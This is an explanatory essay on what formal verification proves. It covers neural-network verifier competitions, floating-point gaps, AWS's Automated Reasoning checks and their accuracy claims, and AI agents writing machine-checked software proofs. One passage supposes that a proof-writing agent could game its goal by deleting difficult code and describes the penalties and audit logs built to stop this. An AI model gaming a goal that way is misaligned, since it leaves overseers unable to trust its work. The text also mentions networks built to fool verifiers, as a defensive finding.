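The field measures its progress in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which the organisers run every tool on the same questions, using hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and that the main track had 16 sets of questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 sets.

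One set consists of 186 questions about ACAS Xu, including all five on which Reluplex ran out of time. In 2026 three tools settled every question, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds per question. One of them, Vibecheck, came second in the whole competition. Two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. A network's number of parameters (its adjustable numbers) is a poor guide to which questions α,β-CROWN could answer. It proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain more complicated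 functions than ReLU. Also, some questions about the large classifier let only one pixel vary, whereas those about the transformers let every pixel value vary by 1/255. The makers of the transformer questions had also removed the easiest cases.

A proof may also cover very little. In one set of 100 questions, the verifier must show that a classifier gives the same answer when an indoor robot's camera moves slightly. The best tools settled 99 of them, but the movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

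Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers trained with later verification in mind. One, tested on a standard collection of small images in ten categories, classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, a verifier could also prove that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 would not alter the correct answer. When the permitted change was four times as large, a network of the same design, trained for that larger change, classified 57.2% correctly and had proofs for 35.5%. These proofs cover only the test images and the permitted changes to them, not the other images that users will submit.

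Memory also limits the size of network a verifier can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that most bound-propagation tools need the whole network and their own working matrices to fit on one graphics processor. Splitting both across two processors almost halved the peak memory, but it made the bounds much looser for deeper networks. Storing only the weights in pieces left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by about a third on wide networks.

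These methods are still far from working on large language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. A verifier that can only run the model and look at its outputs would, in the worst case, have to try them all. One that reads the weights can do better, but it still needs a compact description of the set of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works towards certificates for BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which are very small by current standards. It covers only bounded neighbourhoods of particular inputs.

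One competition set deals with language, using sentences that ask a chatbot whether it is human or seek medical advice. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then sorts them into two classes. The proofs cover only the small network. For each sentence, researchers generated rewordings and drew a box around the resulting points, and the verifier checked every point in the box. Two tools settled all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Nothing proves that another rewording of the same sentence would fall inside the box, and a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces.

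The verifiers make mistakes. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one, yet eight of the 13 tools lost points for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955 such cases, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one. SobolBox only samples the network and searches for extreme outputs, but it can return "unsat", the verdict a sound verifier gives when it has proved a property. Its author describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

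A verifier's mistakes are hard to catch when nobody knows the right answers. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. But the makers of that set had removed most questions with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so its perfect score is weak evidence that those proofs are correct. To catch such mistakes, other sets include hidden counterexamples or questions with known answers. The organisers eventually want every tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check it, much as Cohn proposed after her work on VIPER.

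### The proved network and the running network

Even a correct verifier usually proves properties of an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the same weights and input can produce slightly different outputs.

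Rounding in the verifier can make its proof wrong even for an ideal network that computes with exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error and restarted from the original equations when it grew too large, but stated that this did not guarantee soundness. Their 130 proofs are therefore valid only if rounding errors did not affect the results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) later demonstrated errors of this kind in two other verifiers.

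A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may fail for the network that actually runs, because computers round. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that bounding the exact output does not necessarily bound the computed one. They also built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but differently on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested missed the difference. Someone has to design such a network to deceive the verifier, so the result matters most to a buyer who verifies a supplier's network. In an honestly trained network, rounding should matter mainly where two scores are almost equal, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs.

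The competition has had to decide which version of a network counts. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the rules, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right. Since 2026 a counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organisers check its output with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on which version is used. A manufacturer could go further and verify the actual program for the actual processor, which for ACAS Xu would be the one in the aircraft. Alternatively, it could use fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit.

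### What the ten properties leave out

The third property is useful for catching a gross error, but it doesn't describe safe flight, even if all the arithmetic is right and the property holds on the aircraft's own computer. Two aircraft flying towards each other at the speeds in the property approach at 1,940 feet a second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn begun at once would move the aircraft about 22 feet sideways. If they are on a direct collision course at the same height, any advice comes too late. The property would also hold for a network that always advised a weak left turn.

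The property also covers fewer situations than its description in words suggests. Headings run from −π to π, and an intruder flying directly towards the aircraft is at the end of that scale. The condition ψ ≥ 3.10 therefore includes headings up to 2.4 degrees from that line, but on only one side. An intruder with a heading of −3.12 is just as dangerous, but the proof does not apply to it. The property covers about one part in 40 million of the possible inputs. The researchers chose a region where bad advice would be dangerous, so the small fraction alone isn't a fair criticism. But even together, the ten properties leave most combinations of aircraft position, speed and heading unexamined on most of the 45 networks.

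Each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment. In flight the aircraft turns, the intruder moves, the sensors take new readings, and the system may switch to another of the 45 networks. Whether the aircraft avoid each other depends on the whole sequence of readings, advice and movement. Katz and colleagues noted that others had analysed a table-based version of ACAS X to find regions where no collision can occur, but they left proving that the networks' advice avoids collisions to future work. The proofs also take the five inputs as given. If a sensor reports that the intruder is 3,000 feet away when it is 1,700 feet away, the network may satisfy every property and still give the wrong advice.

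Verifiers can handle some closed loops. One competition set has 80 questions about whether a learned controller keeps a simulated drone stable, and two tools settled all of them. To make this feasible, the set replaces the equations of the drone's motion with another small neural network trained to approximate them. The proofs are therefore about a controller flying an approximation of a drone, and only flight tests or a bound on the error could connect them to a real one. Proofs about whole AI systems acting in the world would have the same limitation.

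### What Europe's aviation regulator does with formal methods

The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out "learning assurance", a body of evidence about the data, the training and the trained model. Among other things, a developer should show that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output, and that the model copes with unusual conditions. Formal methods are one possible way to show this, alongside testing.

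EASA had examined that option with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in a joint report of April 2023, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. The example was a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft part will last, and Collins contributed networks of this kind to the competition. Some of the properties require the estimate to stay stable when several sensor readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require it to move consistently in one direction as readings get steadily worse, or to stay within an expected range for given inputs. In 2026 seven tools settled all 62 questions, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

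These properties suit formal methods because engineers can write them as inequalities over a few hundred measurements. Proving them doesn't show that the network's estimates are right, so the developer also has to compare those estimates with parts that have worn out. Ashmore and colleagues separate verification of a trained model from its deployment, when engineers connect it to the rest of the system, monitor it and update it. An aircraft maker would need evidence from deployment too.

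## Amazon's "up to 99% verification accuracy"

An engineer can write a limit on a sensor reading as an inequality, but a chatbot's answer about parental leave has to be translated into logic before a solver (a program that works out whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once) can check it. Automated Reasoning checks, a product of Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses language models to do this translation, which researchers call autoformalisation. AWS released a preview in December 2024 and the full version in August 2025, as part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for applications built on language models. It has advertised the checks both as proof and as up to 99% accurate.

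### From a staff handbook to a verdict

A customer starts by uploading a document. Suppose a staff handbook says that full-time employees who have worked for the company for more than 12 months can take parental leave. A language model turns the document into variables and rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, part of the product's documentation, gives this rule as an example:

if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave

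Each variable also has a description in plain English, which guides later translations. The customer can edit the rules and descriptions and try them on sample questions.

An employee then tells the company's chatbot that she works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and asks whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot answers yes. Several language models separately translate this exchange into premises and a claim:

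premises: isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18

claim: eligibleForParentalLeave = true

The solver checks whether the rule and the premises could be true while the claim is false. They cannot, because the rule makes anyone who meets these premises eligible. The claim therefore follows from the policy, and the verdict is "valid". A claim that contradicts the policy gets "invalid". If the policy allows the claim to be either true or false, the verdict is "satisfiable", and the solver gives one scenario in which the claim is true and another in which it is false. Other verdicts cover contradictory premises and text that the models translate differently or cannot translate.

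Only the solver's step is a proof. Language models extract the rules from the document and translate the exchange, and AWS warns in its documentation that the translation "may contain errors". AWS estimates the quality of both the extraction and the translation. A fidelity report gives scores from 0 to 1 for how fully and how accurately the rules represent the document. A confidence score is the share of models whose translations of the exchange agree in meaning.

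Agreement shows only that the models translated the exchange the same way. Suppose the employee first joined 18 months ago, left for a year and then came back, and the handbook counts only continuous employment. All the models might write tenureMonths = 18. The confidence score would be 1.0, and the solver would return "valid" because its proof correctly follows from a false premise. Cohn made a similar mistake by hand when she swapped two lines of VIPER's block drawing, and her prover could not detect it either.

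The verdict doesn't block anything. The customer's application has to decide whether to show the answer, have the chatbot rewrite it or pass the question to a person.

### What 99% could mean

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) offered "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate, and said the company's tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". The percentage came with the full release, when AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. That month, AWS also published a blog post titled *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning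 checks in Sydney* (2026), published in June, repeated the figure and attributed the assurance to "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing".

These phrases are inconsistent, because a proof has no percentage. The 99% must come from running the system on a sample and counting, which is the kind of testing that AWS contrasts with its product. "Provable assurance" fairly describes the solver's step but not the whole process of getting from a handbook to a verdict. "Up to" weakens the figure further, since the claim would also be true of a tool that is right 60% of the time. AWS did not define the figure in any of these announcements, although US regulators have challenged other companies over accuracy figures.

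The definition of accuracy matters. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If 99% of the answers that the tool approves are right, a measure statisticians call precision, it might approve 900 answers, 891 of them right and 9 wrong. It could not approve 10 wrong answers, because even if it also approved all 900 right ones, the proportion would fall below 99%.

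If instead the tool approves 99% of the right answers, it again approves 891 of them, but it could also approve all 100 wrong ones without changing the figure. A tool that approved everything would score 100% on this measure, which statisticians call recall.

"Accuracy at detecting correct responses" sounds most like recall. "Verification accuracy" sounds more like the share of all verdicts, both approvals and refusals, that are right. Under that second reading, 99% accuracy would let at most 10 wrong answers through.

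### The published test

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system "exceeds 99% soundness". A later version under the same title, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the AWS team tested it. They took a collection of questions and answers about policy documents and made some of the answers wrong, for example by removing a necessary condition or swapping yes and no. This gave 377 valid answers and 186 that the system should not approve. They ran each of the 563 three times, because language models can give different outputs for the same input, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

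The system approved 169 right answers and 10 wrong ones. It did not approve another 962 right answers, often because it left them undecided. The table compares these results with what a score of 99% would mean for the chatbot's 1,000 answers.

| Measure | What it counts | Wrong answers let through at 99% | Result in AWS's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | approvals that are right | at most 9 of 100 | 94.4% |
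| Recall | right answers that the tool approves | up to all 100 | 14.9% |
| Accuracy | verdicts of any kind that are right | at most 10 of 100 | 42.4% |
| AWS's "soundness" | decisions other than wrong approvals | at most 10 of 100 | 99.4% |

Only the last measure reaches 99%. Logicians would not recognise it as soundness, which a verifier either has or lacks. The researchers define it as

1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

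and 1 − 10/1,689 is 99.4%. They chose it over precision because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. That is a sensible thing to want to know. But the measure counts every refusal as a success, including the refusal of a right answer, so a tool that approved nothing would score 100%. The researchers acknowledge this and report recall as well. LINC, an older system that they tested for comparison, scored 99.9% while failing to produce any verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases.

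The score also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If 1% of its answers are wrong, a tool that approves everything has 99% soundness.

The test gives only weak support for "exceeds 99%". Even if the 1,689 decisions had been independent, ten wrong approvals would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of wrong approvals at about 1.0%. The decisions were repeated runs on 563 answers, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the altered answers are not public. The researchers also concede that their alterations may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make in practice.

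If the tool performed on the 1,000 answers as it did in the test, it would approve about 134 of the 900 right answers and 2 of the 100 wrong ones. For a bank, so few approved errors may be worth the cost of having staff or a second model handle the more than 760 right answers that the tool held back. The 42.4% accuracy figure understates the usefulness of such a tool because it counts delaying a right answer as being as bad as approving a wrong one. Approving everything in the test would have scored 67%. But a customer who read "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" would hardly expect the tool to approve only about one correct response in seven.

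The system looks less impressive when compared with a simpler method. The researchers also had a language model judge each answer directly three times, and approved an answer only if all three judgments agreed. This method approved 366 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so 7.6% of its approvals were wrong, compared with 5.6% for the system with the solver. The system with the solver approved a third as many wrong answers, but fewer than half as many answers in total.

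Much of its caution comes from requiring three translations to agree. With a single translation it approved 317 right answers and 27 wrong ones.

### What gets lost between the document and the logic

AWS calls variable descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. If tenureMonths is described only as "How long the employee has worked", a model may not convert "2 years" into 24 months. AWS's blog post about the preview, *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks*, describes the variable for full-time work as "works more than 20 hours per week". A model may not recognise that this applies to an employee who writes only "full-time". Listing the phrases that people use solves this, but somebody has to predict them.

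The way a rule is written can also change its meaning. The example rule makes employees eligible after 12 months, but it does not make anyone ineligible before then. If the chatbot tells someone with three months' service that she can take leave, the solver will return "satisfiable", because nothing in the rule contradicts the claim. Most people would read the handbook's sentence as excluding her. For the solver to return "invalid", the policy needs a second rule that only full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible.

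An incomplete policy is more dangerous because it can lead to a wrong answer being approved. Suppose the handbook also requires a form, but the language model missed that sentence. The solver would then approve an unconditional yes for an employee who has not submitted the form. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims that a fake doctor's note allows them to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the verdict may be "valid". The system will probably list "fake" as text it could not translate, but the application has to check that list.

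Some documents have no single correct translation. The AWS researchers worked through Ryanair's refund policy, which says passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours. They could not tell whether the entitlement covered only passengers who then did not travel. After several hours of human editing, recall on a set of 62 test cases rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. This is encouraging, but only 18 of the cases called for a refusal, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be about 15%. The researchers had also used roughly two thirds of the test cases while editing.

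In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026), Amazon's Byron Cook, one of the researchers, listed "getting autoformalization right" first among the field's biggest challenges, followed by getting groups of people to agree on what rules mean. In the same interview, he said the product lets customers "prove correctness for their own AI outputs".

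### Why a solver is still worth having

A language model that judges an answer can support a wrong verdict with a plausible paragraph. The solver gives an auditor the translated premises, the claim and the rules that determined the verdict, and the auditor can run them through another prover. The same formulas will give the same verdict, but translating the same sentence again might produce different formulas and a different verdict.

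The researchers demonstrate this with an invented park where admission is $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax on "the final expense". Visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission, though using them caps the discount at 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. Two Claude models from 2025 agreed with the chatbot. They calculated that the visit would cost $35.75 without credits and assumed that credits would make it more expensive. The solver found a counterexample in which the senior buys 15 credits for $9 and the visit costs $35.34 in total.

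This is a good catch, but it depends on how the translation treats "the final expense". The $35.34 assumes that the tax applies to what the visitor spends, including the discounted price of the credits. If the tax applies to the full admission fee of $38.13, the visit with credits costs $35.94 and the chatbot was right. A language model chose the first meaning before the solver did the arithmetic. Because the system shows its formulas, the park's manager could at least find that choice and correct it.

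Formalising a document can also expose conflicts that readers miss. Ryanair's policy first denies a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later allows refunds for passengers who were denied boarding. The language model had written these as two rules without making the second an exception to the first. When a test question described a passenger denied boarding, the system reported a contradiction and identified both rules.

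The feedback can also help a chatbot improve its answers. On real customer-facing policies, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of answers with a "valid" verdict from 9% to 46%, but the same system gave the feedback and marked the results. In a separate experiment on the altered question set, two other language models judged the final answers after up to ten rounds. Soundness was 89.9% if one judge is taken as correct and 93.9% if the other is. The judges make mistakes, but a chatbot that keeps rewriting until a checker approves is also likely to produce some wrong answers that the checker accepts.

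### Research on faithful translation

Several groups worked on the translation step in 2026, including people at AWS. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studied translations that run without error and produce the expected verdict but mean something different from a reference translation. Reversing a "greater than" sign can do this, because the original and reversed formulas may both be satisfiable. Of the 950 language-model translations in the benchmark, 260 had this fault. Customers might see a different share, since the benchmark excludes translations that failed to run.

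The solver's verdict cannot reveal these faults, because it is the same with or without them. The researchers compared detection methods by the probability that each would score a randomly chosen faithful translation above a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing would score 50%. Comparing five translations and favouring the most common scored 86%, and a language model that the researchers trained for the task scored 96%. That is a large improvement, but the model only estimates whether a translation is faithful and does not prove it.

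Another approach, used by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, is to turn a statement into logic, turn the logic back into English, formalise that English again, and use a formal tool to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried the method on two Texas legal codes. Agreement is some evidence of a faithful translation, but if a model drops a condition when first formalising the statement, it may produce English without that condition, and the second formula will then match the first. When Singh and colleagues tested round-trip translation as a detector on 488 examples, it scored only 58%.

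*Safe Autoformalization*, by Acar and Goldweber of AWS (2026), aims for less than an exact translation of a sentence into a formula. For example, the requirement that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated could become a formula that requires certificates from both sides and a signed token, one that requires only the certificates, or one that accepts any valid credential. A company that enforces a rule needs a formula at least as strict as the sentence was meant to be, so one that is too strict is safer than one that is too loose.

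Their method has a solver order the candidates from strict to loose. It starts with a strict candidate that meets the requirement, then moves to looser ones, asking a language model at each step whether the extra cases the looser formula allows would still satisfy the sentence. If the model wrongly answers no, the company ends up with an unnecessarily strict rule, but if it wrongly answers yes, the rule can allow a violation. The researchers gave a machine-checked proof that the chosen formula is safe as long as the model never wrongly answers yes.

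Experts judged the method safe in all 20 cases they examined. Choosing the most common meaning among the candidates was unsafe in five of the 20. AWS's product is stricter by default, because it requires every translation to agree, but the result shows how often a majority of models can produce a formula that is too loose. The new method's condition does not always hold. The researchers found three unsafe choices among a further 152 statements, and there may have been more, since they inspected only the cases that another language model had flagged.

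AWS has extended its claim from chatbots to agents, which act by calling software tools. At its conference in December 2026, the company introduced Greenlight, which blocks tool calls that break a customer's rules. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said the logic proves "there is no chance of misinterpretation" (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). Checking a tool call should need less translation than checking a chatbot's sentence, because a tool call is a structured command, such as a refund with an amount and an account number.

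Misinterpretation can still occur when the rules are first written. According to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), a language model drafts the rules from the customer's documents and records, the service flags any conflicts, and the customer's staff approve the rules. Staff can also see which past tool calls a proposed rule would have blocked, which should help them catch rules that are too strict. Rules that are too loose or missing are harder to notice. To find those problems, staff at one early customer, the mortgage-audit company LoanLogics, would have to compare the drafted rules with all of the thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks that the company wants its agents to follow.

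## Machine-checked proofs of software in 2026

Amazon's checks need a language model to turn a handbook into logic, and the model can make a mistake before the solver starts. Proofs about software don't need that step, because code already has an exact meaning. For decades specialists have proved theorems about programs with proof assistants, such as the HOL system that Cohn used on VIPER, but this took too much work for most projects. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core that took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. In 2026 AI agents began to write such proofs in weeks or months.

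### A compression library that agents wrote and proved

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a new version of the widely used compression library zlib, along with proofs about it. They worked in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small checking program, accepts a proof only if every step follows. One of the main theorems concerns a round trip:

decompress(compress(d)) = d, for every d smaller than one gigabyte.

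According to the theorem, compressing less than a gigabyte of data at any compression setting and then decompressing the result returns exactly the original data. The theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller, so a pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. It covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way. Other theorems in the library cover parts of the compression format and its checksum.

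In April 2026 the blogger kirancodes set a Claude agent to attack lean-zip, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation, in case evidence of the proofs made the agent stop searching early. The agent mainly used fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 more files that imitated past attacks on zlib. It found two faults, neither of them a memory fault in lean-zip's own code.

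One was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The computer holds this sum in 64 bits, so it starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes can claim that its contents take up 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The sum is then

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23.

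The runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then reads the file into them, writing past the end. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then.

The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads a ZIP archive's header. If the header gives a size of several exabytes, the parser tries to reserve that much memory without checking it against the actual size of the file, and the program crashes. The standard unzip program makes that check.

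Both faults are consistent with the round-trip theorem, which covers only two functions that take bytes already in memory and return other bytes. The crash was in the archive parser, which runs before those functions and had no theorems proved about it. The overflow was in the runtime, which is part of the trusted computing base. Lean's logic treats an array as a sequence of bytes, and the runtime has to implement that correctly on a real computer. More theorems about compression would not have exposed the overflow, though a theorem about the parser might have ruled out the crash.

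It is easy to misjudge what a proof covers. kirancodes describes the stripped-down copy as "purely the verified code", but reports later in the same post that no theorem ever covered the archive parser. The 105 million fuzzing runs are also weaker evidence than they appear. The rule of three, which would put the failure rate below one in 35 million, does not apply here because fuzzers generate new inputs from old ones and look for unusual cases.

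### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports work with Theorem, a formal-methods company, on libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Each library comes with one or more harnesses, short programs that take arbitrary bytes and pass them to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these harnesses, from 123 libraries, into theorems.

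As Lim and colleagues explain, the pipeline first compiles the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. The compiler adds checks that crash the program as soon as it touches memory it should not, so that silent damage becomes visible. The pipeline then combines the program with two mathematical models, one of what each RISC-V instruction does and one of how Linux treats a running process. From these it generates the theorem mechanically:

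for every input smaller than 64 MB, and every response the modelled Linux can give, the program exits normally.

There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million such inputs. A proof can cover them all by using a fact that every step of the program preserves, for example that the reading position never passes the end of the data. A Claude agent searches for such facts and writes the proof for Rocq, another proof assistant. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, but nobody has to read it because Rocq's kernel checks it.

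When the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the pipeline generates a new theorem about the patched program. An agent whose only goal was a program that never crashes could delete the difficult parts. The pipeline therefore penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for an audit.

The agent found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on the Russian software-news site OpenNET. The bugs' value doesn't depend on the theorems, since a maintainer can run the bad input and watch the library fail.

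OpenNET describes a second experiment, in which Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of Python's behaviour. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases. The proof shows only that the interpreter matches the formal account, so the evidence that it behaves like the Python people use comes from the tests.

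### What the no-crash proofs take on trust

The trusted computing base here includes the harness, the wording of the theorem, the models of RISC-V and Linux, the Rocq kernel, and the computer that Rocq runs on. It excludes the compiler because the theorem is about the compiled machine code. This is an advantage over proofs about source code, since compilers have bugs.

However, the proofs cover only single-threaded RISC-V programs with everything built in and a fixed memory budget, and they do not cover faulty hardware. Anthropic acknowledges that most people instead use these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them at run time to glibc, the usual C library on Linux.

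*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) compares two versions of the code that tests whether two pieces of text are equal. The RISC-V version, from a simpler C library, has 14 instructions, while the version that glibc selects for Leip's x86 processor has 316. Leip's team has proved a security property of a complete x86 program that uses glibc. The theorem assumes one particular model of processor and does not rule out a crash while glibc is starting up.

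The models can also be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote a proof about xv6, a small operating-system kernel, in 102 days. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long and covers 6,657 lines of code. In the process, the researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V model, which they had assumed was correct. Comparing a model's predictions with the behavior of real processors can catch more such errors, but, as Cohn argued about VIPER, no proof can establish that a model matches a physical device.

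Outsiders can check only some of the October work. Lim and colleagues found published proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries. Anthropic chose to release proofs for targets whose code needed no changes, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. Where Claude patched a library, the theorem applies to the patched copy, so it gives no assurance to people who still run the unpatched version.

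### The theorem and the headline

The day after the announcement, Smith (2026) published *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*. EconoTimes instead put the 239 entry points in its headline, and said that the libraries might have other bugs. Anthropic's summary accurately refers to "security properties in the compiled code" of the libraries, but the introduction also calls for ways to prove that code is free of bugs, which is much more than a no-crash theorem proves.

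Lim and colleagues built a toy library to show that a valid no-crash proof can miss a bug. The library has functions to open a data stream, read from it and close it. The read function should never return more bytes than remain in the stream, but it mistakenly compares each request with the stream's total length. If the stream holds 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the first read is fine, but the second runs from position 40 to position 80, 16 bytes past the end. The no-crash theorem is still true and its proof is valid, because the library's harness opens the stream, reads only once and closes it. Any program that reads in chunks, as programs normally do, can run into the bug.

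They also measured what share of the functions each library offers to programmers appears in its harness. The average across 29 libraries was 22.1%, with 58% for zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads JSON data. This measure is rough. One call to a parsing function may run most of a parser's internal code, so the proofs probably reach more code than the 22.1% average suggests. But even a harness that includes every function can call them in only one order.

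Lim and colleagues propose replacing these harnesses with ones that turn the input bytes into any legal sequence of calls. Their harnesses refer to 89.3% of the functions on average, and fuzzing with them exposed new bugs, though the paper gives no count. These harnesses are harder to prove because the agent must reason about every state that a long series of calls could produce. The researchers have published them without proofs, as a challenge.

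A library can also be wrong without crashing. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* pointed out that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A parser that read every 1,000 as 100 could exit normally on every input. Some harnesses test for more than crashes, for instance by compressing data and checking that it decompresses correctly, and the proof then covers that property too.

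*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's proofs of more ambitious properties, for the reference software for the Signal messaging protocol. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. The proofs apply to Signal's unmodified code, compiled for ARM processors. They run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust. A reviewer can skip more than 99% of the text, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully.

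### Proving properties of a program

In November 2026 the software researcher Alperen Keles proposed dropping the phrase "formally verified software". *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should instead speak of "formally verifying X properties of Y" and list what they proved, what they trusted and what they left out. Keles starts from a difference between proofs and tests. A test that finds a bug shows that the program fails on some input, and anyone can rerun it. A proof makes a claim about all inputs, so a single mistake in the definitions, the model or the prover can undermine it, and all three are hard for an outsider to review.

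Calling software "verified" used to do less harm. When researchers called seL4 a verified microkernel, others assumed that the theorem was worth proving, because nobody would spend years on a trivial one. Peer reviewers examined the work and other teams built on it. Keles adds that such systems still had bugs. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, and Keles guesses that the volume of "formally verified" software has grown perhaps a thousandfold, to far more than reviewers can examine.

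There are already disputes over the label "verified". In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that uses formal verification. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked it on GitHub and accused it of bad faith, then published a long reply about the strengths and limits of formal methods. A list of proved and unproved parts at the top of each library would have given the two sides less to argue about, though it would not have prevented the bugs.

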